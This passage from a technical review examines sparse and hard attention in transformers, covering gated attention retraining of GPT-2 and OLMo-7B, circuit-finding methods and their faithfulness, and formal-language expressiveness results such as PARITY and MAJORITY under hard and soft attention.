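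The gates use a transformer's existing queries and keys, so they suit a pretrained model. Draye and colleagues train the gates with straight-through Gumbel-softmax.

Closing a token's gate removes its value vector from the output, but its score still counts in the softmax denominator and so reduces the weights of tokens with open gates. For example, if a head with vectors of length 64, as in GPT-2, has one open token with a dot product of 6 and 63 closed tokens with dot products of −6, the open token's weight is only about 0.07. The model can compensate with larger value vectors, but a list of open edges would not show that the closed tokens affected the output.

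### Closing gates without raising the loss

Training has to close as many gates as possible without making the model worse. Lei and colleagues found that a fixed penalty on open gates was hard to set, because too large a penalty closed all of them. They instead chose a target τ for the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. In Draye and colleagues' version, the model minimises

Σₗ (expected number of open gates in layer l) + λ × (loss − τ)

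and training also adjusts λ, which rises when the loss is above τ and falls when it is below. If the target is 3.50 and the loss is 3.60, λ grows and training concentrates on predicting text. Once the loss drops below 3.50, λ shrinks and training goes back to closing gates. When OLMo-7B's loss suddenly jumped at around step 100,000, the pressure to close gates eased automatically and the model recovered.

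SPARTAN itself penalises paths through the network, not single edges. It counts them with the product

(Aᴸ + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

where Aˡ is the table of gates in layer l, and I, the identity matrix, stands for the residual stream. Suppose token 2 reads token 1 in the first layer, and token 3 reads token 2 in the second. No gate connects token 3 to token 1, but the product contains a 1 for that pair, because information can travel between them. Draye and colleagues add up the edges in each layer separately. Their training therefore puts no direct pressure on the number of tokens that can reach a position through intermediaries.

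Lei and colleagues checked their gates in two simulated environments where they knew which objects affected each other. They counted how many edges they would have to add or remove to turn the model's graph into the true one. In a version of the video game Pong, the average was 1.51 for SPARTAN and 6.37 for an ordinary transformer. In a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the averages were 1.17 and 6.29. The ordinary transformer had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers turned its soft weights into edges with whichever cut-off gave the best score. SPARTAN also predicted slightly more accurately in both environments.

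This is good evidence that gates can find the connections that matter. But Lei and colleagues separated the objects for the model beforehand, so each token began with information about one object. Nobody has a true graph of which words should influence which in ordinary text.

### How few edges remain

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
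| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Permitted edges per head | 2,080 | 131,328 |
| Open edges per head (average) | 4.6 | 578 |
| Tokens read per position, per head (average) | 0.07 | 1.1 |

The last three rows assume that the percentages refer to the edges a left-to-right model allows, where each position can attend to itself and everything before it. With 64 tokens, that is 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 edges per head, or 299,520 for GPT-2's 144 heads. At 0.22 percent, about 660 remain open, roughly ten per position across the whole network. If the percentages instead refer to all 64 × 64 pairs, including attention to later tokens, about twice as many edges are open.

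On either count, most heads in the sparse GPT-2 attend to nothing at most positions. This probably explains why its later layers put so little attention on the marker at the start of the text. In the original model, the later layers put much of their attention there, apparently because softmax has to assign the weight somewhere. In the sparse model, attention to the marker drops sharply after the third layer and is close to zero from the sixth.

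Sparse attention makes the models slightly less accurate. Perplexity rises from 32.5 to 33.1 for GPT-2 and from 9.5 to 9.9 for OLMo-7B, though the sparse OLMo-7B stays close to the original on several standard benchmarks. The sparse models were trained on texts much shorter than the maximum they can take, which is 2,048 tokens for OLMo-7B. Draye and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary test with Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. With about 0.4 percent of edges open, the model found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9 percent of the time and a hidden passkey 92.2 percent of the time. A dense version with the same further training scored 91.8 and 92.5 percent. These tasks require only one short passage, so they are a mild test of attention limited to few tokens.

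The retraining took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo-7B, each on a single GPU. Unlike DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the method is not meant to make the model faster. The model must compute every query–key score to set the gates, and the gated attention uses the hardware slightly less efficiently than the standard fast version.

### Activation patching: which heads produce a behaviour

Activation patching is a common way to find the components responsible for a behaviour. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces one component's output with its output on an altered prompt, and measures how the answer changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the effect of a component S as

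effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is a measure of the answer, such as the score of the right token minus the score of a wrong one.

One of Draye and colleagues' prompts is "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", which the model should continue with a number above 63. The altered prompt has 1301 in place of 1363. If M is normally 4 but falls to 1 when one head's output comes from the altered prompt, that head's effect is 3, so it carried information about the year. A head that only signals that a number comes next has an effect near zero, because its output is the same for both prompts. Patching therefore finds the heads that respond to the difference between the prompts, and it may miss others that are necessary for the answer.

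Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their effects and counted how many they had to keep to preserve the behaviour. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters and stops just before the last one, they had to keep 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. The sparse model's heads look like induction heads, with each token attending to one earlier position at a fixed distance. This pattern does not show which rule the heads follow, because matching letters in a repeated string are always the same distance apart. A head that matches letters and a head that attends a fixed distance back would therefore produce the same pattern.

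The other tasks were the year task, naming the person who receives something ("Mary gave a ball to"), a longer version of that naming task for OLMo-7B, and completing the documentation for a computer function. To account for 90 percent of the behaviour, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges. The researchers ranked the components separately for each prompt, but the sparse circuits were also generally smaller when each task had a single ranking.

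### Attribution graphs: what the heads carry

Patching shows that a head matters but not what information it moves. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced attribution graphs to help show this. These graphs describe a "replacement model", in which a more readable component, a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the feed-forward networks. The transcoder learns to reproduce what those networks write to the residual stream, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A person can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to words for large things, for example.

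In the graph for a given prompt, the nodes are mainly active features and an edge shows how strongly one feature influences another. To compute an edge, researchers hold the attention weights fixed and calculate

attribution = z × (g · J f)

where z is how active the first feature is, f is the vector it writes, g is the vector that the second feature responds to, and J describes how the rest of the network carries a change from one to the other. Attention heads do not appear as nodes, although they carry everything that moves between tokens. Draye and colleagues found each head's share by blocking it and computing the edge again. If an attribution of 0.8 falls to 0.5, the blocked head carried 0.3.

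Across ten graphs built with GPT-2, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs (attention edges) and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90 percent of the attribution. Calculating one graph also took minutes instead of hours, because a closed gate has an attribution of exactly zero and needs no checking.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the answer "small". Five heads carry 80 percent of that connection in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. All five read from the position of "large" and write to the last position. Because the graph holds attention weights fixed, Draye and colleagues analysed separately why the heads read from that position. They found that features for "large" and "opposite" shape the keys at the position of "large", while features for bracketed or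 quoted text shape the queries at the last position.

This is much closer to a traceable decision than a list of heads is, but it depends on labels that people chose. One feature in the "opposite" group responds to "wider" in phrases such as "the wider region", and one in the "large" group responds to "full of". The model may use these features as their labels suggest, but a reader who knew only the labels would misjudge when the features are active.

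*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raises a more general doubt about the transcoders. It tested them on a small logical problem with a known solution and found that a transcoder could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. The usual penalty for using many features encouraged this. The paper also found preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models. A direct connection from "large" to "small" could hide intermediate steps in this way, though nobody has shown that it does here.

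### From smaller to more understandable

Retraining removed a larger proportion of edges from the whole model than from the circuits. It left GPT-2 with about one edge in 455 and OLMo-7B with one in 227, while the number of edges in the circuits fell by a factor of 97 at most. The circuits therefore take up a larger share of the remaining edges than they did before, and part of their reduction comes from the model having fewer edges to count. The number of heads in a circuit is a fairer measure, since both versions of a model have the same heads, and it fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5.

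A person who studies the smaller circuit still has to work out what each edge carries. The gates leave the value vectors and feed-forward networks as dense as before. Meister and colleagues found that sparse weights do not reliably identify the important input words, which is a reason for caution here too. Draye and colleagues did not test whether people understood the sparse models better, for instance by asking them to predict an output from a circuit. The clearest sign that people might understand them better comes from a toy model trained to add two-digit numbers. In its first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits to be added, and in the second it attends to the carried digit only when there is one.

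The explanation also describes the retrained model, which may not work as the original did. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2, 40 to 50 percent were the same. Only 5 to 10 percent of the most heavily weighted edges matched, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly paired heads. They regard this as expected, since they wanted to reorganise the computation, not preserve it. The mismatch matters little if the sparse model will replace the original, but a circuit found in the sparse model is at best a hypothesis about why the original gave a certain answer.

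Some of the simplification may come from retraining alone. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, argues that such comparisons need a dense model with the same further training as a control. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from image classifiers and retrained them. The circuits for recognising a class then contained about three or nine times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more neurons and other units than in the original model. Retraining without removing any weights also increased the number of units slightly. These experiments removed weights, not attention edges, so they do not contradict the results for GPT-2, but they show that a circuit can be much smaller by one measure and no smaller by another. Draye and colleagues included a retrained dense control in their long-text test, but they compared circuits with those of the original models.

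A model can also have small circuits without being sparse overall. *Self-Ablating Transformers* describes small models that let only the strongest neurons and attention units act, which made their circuits more localised but the models as a whole less sparse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, traced circuits through the ordinary neurons of existing models and found that they were as sparse as circuits built from the features of a separately trained network. If that holds widely, researchers could study the original model and avoid the question of whether retraining changed it.

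Draye and colleagues write that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour" and recommend checking performance and interpretability alongside sparsity.

### Making the weights sparse instead

In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrained the whole network. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those of dense models with the same loss. An edge here is a single non-zero weight, so this figure is not comparable with the 5.4 to 97 for attention edges. A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation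 than a dense model of the same ability, a much larger increase than for sparse attention.

In return, a person can follow a circuit down to individual weights. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the matching quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second's as its value, to copy the mark's type to the end of the string.

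Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes, which is a better test of understanding than the circuit's size. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they expected the model to mistake a long nested list for one that isn't nested. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. But they interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

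*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows how misleading that proxy can be. Drori trained similar models on children's stories and, like Gao and colleagues, found that the sparse ones usually had smaller circuits. The extraction method searches for a small set of nodes that does the task well when everything else is switched off. Drori tested this search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

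In the circuit for "he" and "she", one head spread its attention evenly over the text, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person also gives the right answer. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits used the opposite-gender shortcut, which the full model could not have been relying on.

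Drori blames the search, not weight-sparse training. Draye and colleagues' results probably suffer less from this problem, because the researchers rank heads one at a time by their effect instead of searching for a combination that gives the right answer. Drori likewise expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits, but adds that someone should check.

Other researchers have looked for better evidence than circuit size. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights and could explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones in weight-sparse models, far more than in dense models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) constrained the feed-forward layers, which sparse attention leaves unchanged. Each feed-forward layer in their small story-writing model has 8,192 neurons, of which at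 most 8 can be active at any position. A separate language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to guess which new passages would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for random guessing. This tests whether a description is useful for prediction, though the reader is a language model rather than a person. Nobody has yet reported such a test for the gated attention heads.

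Barez and colleagues' survey, published in November 2026, assesses both approaches. It describes the gains from weight-sparse training as potentially substantial, with smaller circuits and neurons that more often represent one thing. The main drawbacks it lists are unstable training and difficulty with larger models. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For sparse attention, the survey lists the gain as "Makes attention patterns interpretable" and the main drawback as the need to fine-tune a trained model. This assessment is more favorable than Draye and colleagues' own, and it is not independent, because Draye co-wrote the survey. The need for fine-tuning also seems specific to this application, because SPARTAN learned its gates from scratch. Draye and colleagues leave open whether a language model trained with gates from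 the start would develop simpler circuits.

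## What attention to a single token cannot compute

For some tasks, training did not find perfect Transformer Programs that Friedman and colleagues could write by hand. For other tasks, no choice of weights gives the right answer for inputs of every length if each head reads a single token and the number of layers is fixed.

Expressiveness concerns whether suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them or how large the model would have to be. Theorists usually study it with formal languages, such as the set of all bit strings with an even number of 1s. A model recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others, whatever their length.

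### What a head does when scores tie

Unique hard attention always reads exactly one position. If several positions share the highest score, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost of them. Average hard attention, also called saturated attention, divides the weight equally among all the tied positions. For scores of 2, 2 and 1, the weights are:

| Kind of attention | Weights |
|---|---|
| Unique hard, leftmost | 1, 0, 0 |
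| Unique hard, rightmost | 0, 1, 0 |
| Average hard | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Soft | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |

The difference matters even for a simple task like MAJORITY, which asks whether a string has at least as many 1s as 0s. Suppose a head's queries and keys are all zero, so every position has the same score. Average hard attention and soft attention both return the average of the bits, which is 0.6 for 10110 and 0.4 for 10010. A feed-forward network can compare this number with 0.5, so one head is enough for any length, provided the model stores the average precisely enough. A unique-hard head with the same scores copies only one bit. If it breaks ties by choosing the leftmost position, it copies a 1 from both strings, so its output is the same for both.

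That alone doesn't prove that unique hard attention can't count, because a head can select its bit more usefully. If it scores 0s above 1s, it copies a 0 whenever the string contains one, so that single bit shows whether the string is all 1s. A proof has to rule out every such strategy, over several layers and heads.

### Hahn's proof for parity and brackets

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer whose heads each attend to a single token cannot compute PARITY, which asks whether the number of 1s is even, or decide whether brackets are correctly nested. The proof allows any position information, any feed-forward function and unlimited numerical precision. It assumes only that the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed as the input grows.

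The idea is to fix a few bits so that they capture the model's attention. Take a head that scores 1s above 0s and breaks ties to the left. If the first bit is a 1, the head reads it and ignores the rest of the string. The proof extends this to all heads:

1. For each head in the first layer, rank the positions by the highest score each could reach if its bit were chosen to suit that head.
2. Fix a highly ranked position to the bit that gives it this score. The head will never read a position ranked below it, so its output now depends on only a few of the bits that are still free.
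3. Do this for the heads at every position. Hahn shows, by considering bits fixed at random, that some choice works for all of them and still leaves most of the string free.
4. Each first-layer output now depends on a limited number of free bits. Treat these outputs as the new input and repeat the procedure for the next layer.

After the last layer, the model's answer depends on at most c free bits, where c does not grow with the length of the string. The procedure can leave any chosen share of the bits free, such as 90 percent, so a long enough string has a free bit that does not affect the answer. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the model's output, so the model is wrong about one of the two strings.

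For brackets, Hahn first fixes the opening fifth of the string to "(" and the final fifth to ")". The middle can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the model's output depends on too little of it to distinguish the two cases. Unique hard attention can recognise balanced brackets if their nesting is limited to any fixed depth. For a depth of two, one set of heads can mark each adjacent "()" pair, and another can check that the remaining brackets match.

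The argument also fails for languages in which one symbol can determine the answer. A single 0 shows that a string does not consist only of 1s, so once that bit is fixed, the model can answer correctly without the other bits. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) shows that unique hard attention can even recognise palindromes, using two layers of one head each. In the first layer, each position compares its symbol with the one equally far from the other end, and in the second, a head searches for a mismatch. In "abcca", it finds the "b" opposite a "c".

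### Constant-depth circuits

Hao and colleagues generalised Hahn's result with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. The class AC⁰ contains the languages that can be recognised with one circuit for each input length, where the circuits have constant depth and their size grows at most polynomially with the length. Each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs, so a single AND gate can check that all the bits are 1, and that language is in AC⁰. But Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that PARITY and MAJORITY are outside it.

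Every language that unique hard attention recognises is in AC⁰, and MAJORITY is not, so these transformers cannot recognise it. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) sketches a proof that counts the different vectors a model can produce. A string of 100 bits allows 200 combinations of bit and position, so there are at most 200 different input vectors. If a layer has one head, its output at a position depends on the vector already there and the one vector the head copies. This gives at most 200 × 200 = 40,000 possible vectors after the first layer and 1.6 billion after the second.

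For a fixed number of layers, these totals grow only as a power of the length. A circuit can therefore give every vector a short code of 8 bits for the input vectors, 16 after one layer and 31 after two. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) notes that the proof by Hao and colleagues also depends on each position needing only about log n bits for a string of length n. The circuit can look up the score for each pair of codes in a table and find the highest with a few levels of gates. With average hard attention, it would also have to count how many tied positions hold each value, which AC⁰ circuits cannot do.

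Average hard attention can do everything that unique hard attention can. To show this, Hao and colleagues subtract a tiny amount from each score, and the amount increases from left to right. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 might become 1.99, 1.98 and 0.97, so the leftmost of the tied positions now has the highest score and there is nothing to average. Average hard attention can also recognise MAJORITY and balanced brackets of a single type. To check brackets, it compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far at every position. The string is balanced if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end.

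*Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (2023) proves that average hard attention can recognise every language definable in a logic with counting, including PARITY. The known upper limit is TC⁰, which extends AC⁰ circuits with gates that test for a majority. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) proves that average hard attention with floating-point numbers stays within this class.

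### The star-free languages

AC⁰ is only an upper limit, because it contains some languages that unique hard attention cannot recognise. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) proved that a more restricted model recognises exactly the star-free languages. Each head in this model reads either only earlier positions or only later ones, never its own, and the model has no other information about position.

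Star-free languages can be described using single symbols, "or", "not" and joining strings end to end, without an operator for unlimited repetition. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language because they are the strings that do not start with b, do not end with a, and never contain aa or bb. A hard-attention model can check for aa and bb by having each position read the previous symbol and mark an error if it matches its own. The last position then searches for an error. Strings containing only an even number of a's do not form a star-free language, because recognising them requires counting in twos.

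Yang and colleagues prove this result by converting transformers into programs in B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every variable is true or false, and converting programs back into transformers. Every model of this kind therefore has an exactly equivalent program made of readable operations. The program may still be too long to read, since one step that simplifies its attention conditions can make it exponentially larger.

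The restriction also makes the models easier to check by computer. Lin and Barcelo explain that an algorithm can convert each model into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and has a fixed number of states. The algorithm can then decide whether two models agree on inputs of any length, which is a stronger check than running a Transformer Program on every possible short input, as Lee and colleagues did. But Lin and Barcelo also report a 2025 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that the general problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Transformers are hard to analyse because they can be much more compact than equivalent descriptions in other forms. For average hard attention without masks or position information, no algorithm can always decide whether a model accepts at least one string.

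Small changes to the model alter what it can recognise:

- If positions can also read themselves, as in ordinary transformers, the model can no longer distinguish "ab" from "aab", because it cannot tell one symbol from the same symbol repeated.
- If the model receives position signals that repeat at regular intervals, it can recognise strings with an even number of a's and nothing else. PARITY remains impossible, because the positions of the 1s are not regular.
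- Each additional layer makes new languages possible. Finding four a's in a row while ignoring every c takes four layers when heads read only to the left and break ties to the right.

### Tie direction and numerical precision

Yang and colleagues allowed ties to be broken to the left or to the right. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) found in *Unique Hard Attention* that a model is weaker if it reads only earlier positions and always breaks ties to the left. When all scores are equal, a model that breaks ties to the right reads the previous token, but one that breaks them to the left reads the first token in the string. Without position information, no scoring can make the leftmost rule select the previous token at every position.

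The rightmost rule can reproduce the leftmost one in two steps. To find the first "a", one layer marks every position that has an "a" somewhere before it. The next layer selects the only "a" without a mark, which is the first one.

Jerad and colleagues combined their proof with an earlier result by Li and Cotterell to compare hard and soft attention at fixed precision, where each number is stored in a fixed number of bits regardless of input length. At fixed precision, soft attention, average hard attention and leftmost-hard attention all recognise the same languages, and rightmost-hard attention recognises more. Hard attention can therefore be stronger than soft attention, the reverse of the result for MAJORITY.

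With fixed precision, averaging loses its advantage on very long strings because it can no longer represent an accurate count. If a model stores three decimal places, the averages for 500,000 and 500,001 ones in a million bits are both stored as 0.500. Results showing that soft attention can compute functions outside AC⁰ usually let the precision, measured in bits, grow with the logarithm of the input length.

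| Kind of attention | Main assumptions | Languages recognised | MAJORITY | PARITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any position information | Within AC⁰ | No | No |
| Unique hard, rightmost | Reads earlier tokens only, no position information | Exactly the star-free languages | No | No |
| Unique hard (leftmost), average hard or soft | As above, with fixed precision | The same smaller part of the star-free languages | No | No |
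| Average hard or soft | Position information, precision that grows with length | Within TC⁰ | Yes | Yes |

Jerad and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why real transformers struggle with the flip-flop task. The input contains "write" instructions, each followed by a symbol, and after a "read" instruction the model must repeat the most recently written symbol. Rightmost-hard attention can find the latest "write" directly. Soft attention at fixed precision cannot do this for every input length without position information, which may be one reason position encodings that favour recent tokens help in practice.

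### Parity with soft attention

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, worked out weights with which a two-layer soft-attention transformer recognises PARITY at any length. In their version, the model accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. For the string 10110, with a marker in front at position 0, it works as follows:

1. A head gives all six positions equal weight and averages the bits, which gives 3/6.
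2. A feed-forward network at each position uses this average to check whether the position's number equals the number of 1s. Only position 3 passes, and the network marks it.
3. Two heads in the second layer read the mark. One gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones. The model subtracts the second result from the first, and the difference is positive because 3 is odd.

If n, the number of positions including the marker, is even, the size of the difference is only 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant that sets how strongly the heads prefer odd or even positions. With c = 1, the model is always right, but it gives the correct answer a probability of only 51.1 percent for this string and 50.00004 percent when n is 1,000. Hahn had proved that confidence must fall to some degree as n grows, because changing one symbol can change the output of an ordinary soft-attention model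 by at most a constant divided by n. Chiang and Cholak also showed how to make the model confident with layer normalisation, a rescaling step. This works at all lengths only if the step omits a small constant that standard software includes to avoid dividing by zero.

Their hand-built model made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but when they trained transformers of the same depth on PARITY, none learned it. They examined one weight in the hand-built model and found that the error rose and fell so rapidly around the weight's correct value that gradient descent would have little chance of reaching it.

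Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, had the same difficulty with a four-layer soft-attention model. After training on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, the model was right on only 49.7 to 59.1 percent of its training examples, depending on the random seed. There are only 256 such strings, so nearly all of them appeared many times in training. The failure must lie in training rather than in generalising to new strings.

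A likely reason is sensitivity, the average number of bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the sensitivity of PARITY equals the length of the string. For MAJORITY, a flip matters only when the vote is very close, and the sensitivity grows roughly as the square root of the length. Earlier work by Hahn and Rofin showed that a transformer's good solutions for a highly sensitive function lie in narrow, isolated regions of weight space.

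Altabaa and colleagues also trained models on MAJORITY. The models learned the task at every length tried, up to 256 bits, and some trained only on strings of up to 32 bits also worked at 256. This is good evidence that soft attention can count in practice in a way that, according to theory, unique hard attention cannot.

One study compared the predictions of several theories with what its models learned on 19 tasks. The star-free theory was right on 15 tasks, and TC⁰ on only 10. But many of the models' failures may have the same cause as the failure on PARITY, since a theory can correctly predict that a transformer will fail even if the real obstacle is training.

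Averaging alone isn't enough either. Altabaa and colleagues describe a series of lookup tasks that a single soft-attention head can solve with width proportional to the task's difficulty, m. At fixed depth and precision, a transformer whose heads always spread their attention evenly needs width that grows almost as fast as 2^m. A general-purpose model therefore needs both to average over many tokens and to pick out particular ones.

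### Simulating hard attention with soft attention

Soft attention comes close to hard attention when one score is far above the rest. But Veličković and colleagues showed that a fixed gap between the best score and the others cannot keep attention on one token as the input grows. One solution is to multiply the queries by a factor that increases with the input length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a construction that raises the gap to log 8n for an input of n tokens, so that all the other tokens together have less than an eighth of the weight. If the head reads values of 0 or 1, its output is within an eighth of the correct value, and a small feed-forward network can round it. The match can also be exact if the gap is so large that the hardware rounds the weights of lower-scoring tokens to zero. Tokens tied for the highest score then share the weight equally, so the result is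 average hard attention, not unique hard attention.

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) proves that soft attention with scores scaled in this way can reproduce any transformer with average hard attention. Position values that grow without limit can help reproduce some kinds of these transformers. Neither method meets the conditions of Hahn's proof for soft attention. Lin and Barcelo still list as an open question whether ordinary softmax transformers can recognise everything that unique hard attention can.

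Scaling also helps trained models. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to decide whether a string starts with a 1. Models trained on strings of length 10 did little better than chance at length 1,000, because the first token's weight became too small. Multiplying the scores by log n fixed this. In English–Vietnamese translation, the same change raised the BLEU score from 11.4 to 12.4 for models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

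### More layers and written steps

The impossibility proofs for unique hard attention assume a fixed number of layers and a single pass through the model. If the number of layers can grow with the input, heads that read one token each can compute PARITY by combining bits in pairs. Writing 1 for an odd number of 1s and 0 for an even number, the string 10110110 reduces as follows:

| Stage | Values |
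|---|---|
| Input | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| After one layer | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| After two layers | 1, 0 |
| After three layers | 1 |

The string has five 1s, so the answer is correct. Each layer halves the number of values, so 1,024 bits need 10 layers and about a million bits need 20. At every stage, a position needs only its own value and one other.

A model can also write intermediate results, called a chain of thought, and read them back. To compute PARITY, it can write at each step the parity of the bits read so far, as in the Discrete Transformer's running-parity task.

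The saving in layers requires more steps. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) cites a proof that a hard-attention transformer needs a chain at least proportional to the length of the string. The paper also studies dividing the string among several copies of a model, which can save time but cannot reduce the total work by more than a constant factor. If 16 copies each process 64 of 1,024 bits and then merge their results in pairs, the task takes roughly 64 + 4 sequential steps instead of 1,024.

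Transformers that write out intermediate steps can compute much more than PARITY. Yang and colleagues cite proofs that, if the number of steps can grow as a power of the input length, transformers with average hard attention can recognise exactly the languages that an ordinary computer can decide in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can carry out any computation.

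Altabaa and colleagues found a similar difference in large language models. None of the five models they tested could reliably determine the parity of 128 bits without intermediate reasoning. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of their tasks up to that size but failed on some, including binary addition.

### What the results mean for a model of fixed size

A proof that no single model works at every length does not show the length at which a particular model will fail. A large enough network could, for example, memorise the answers for strings of up to 20 bits.

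The constants in Hahn's proof show how far away the guaranteed failure can be. If each first-layer vector depends on at most c free bits, the procedure that removes one layer raises this limit to

c × (2ᶜ × k × H + 1)

where H is the number of heads and k is the number of highly ranked candidates that the proof considers for each head. With c = 1, H = 8 and k = 10, the limit after one layer is 161. Applying the formula again gives more than 10⁵², and the proof actually requires a larger k, which raises the limit further. For a two-layer model with eight heads, this argument therefore guarantees an error only on strings far longer than any that exist. Other arguments may give tighter limits.

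A positive result can be just as remote from practice. The proof that soft attention can recognise MAJORITY at every length requires numerical precision that grows with the length, but a real model's precision is fixed. Even with enough precision, a language model may not have learned the method. The large language models that Altabaa and colleagues tested failed at MAJORITY on 128 bits without reasoning, although their much smaller specialised models succeeded on 256 bits.

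The limits also apply differently to the interpretable models. Hahn's proof covers the standard Discrete Transformer when its inputs are bits, because each head copies one number from one position. The model therefore cannot compute PARITY from the bits alone at every length. Transformer Programs also have counting heads, so a single head can count the 1s and a lookup table can convert the count into a parity. The table needs an entry for every possible count, so a given program works only up to a fixed length. The proofs for unique hard attention do not cover the gated version of GPT-2, because its heads can still blend several tokens.

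## What limited connections cost in layers and work

Many efficient transformers keep soft attention but limit which tokens each position can attend to. A head can still average over several tokens, so Hahn's proof for single-token attention doesn't apply. But these models may need more layers to pass information from one token to another, and some of it may be lost along the way.

### How information spreads through a fixed pattern

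Suppose a model reads eight tokens, and each can attend only to itself and its immediate neighbours. Information from token 2 reaches token 1 in the first layer, from token 3 in the second, and from token 8 only in the seventh. Adding a relay token that can attend to every token, and that every token can attend to, shortens this to two layers. The relay collects information from all eight tokens in the first layer, and token 1 attends to the relay in the second.

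| Pattern | Connections, 8 tokens | Connections, 1,000 tokens | Layers until any token can affect any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 22 | 2,998 | 7 for 8 tokens, 999 for 1,000 |
| Neighbours and a relay | 39 | 4,999 | 2 |
| Full attention | 64 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

With the relay, the number of connections grows only in proportion to the length of the input. Yun, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough*, proved that this can be enough to approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences as closely as one likes. Their theorem sets three conditions on the pattern:

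- Every token can read itself.
- It is possible to arrange all the tokens in a chain in which each one directly reads the one before it.
- After some finite number of layers, every token can affect every other.

The relay pattern meets all three conditions, with the chain running from token 1 to token 8 and then to the relay. The theorem also requires that multiplying the scores by a large enough number puts nearly all the weight on a clear winner, which is true of both softmax and entmax.

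The third condition is unavoidable, because a token's output can't depend on a token that never affects it. The chain, however, is unnecessary. *A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for patterns that only have to connect every pair of tokens within some number of layers. That many attention layers are enough if the model can have as many feed-forward layers as it needs.

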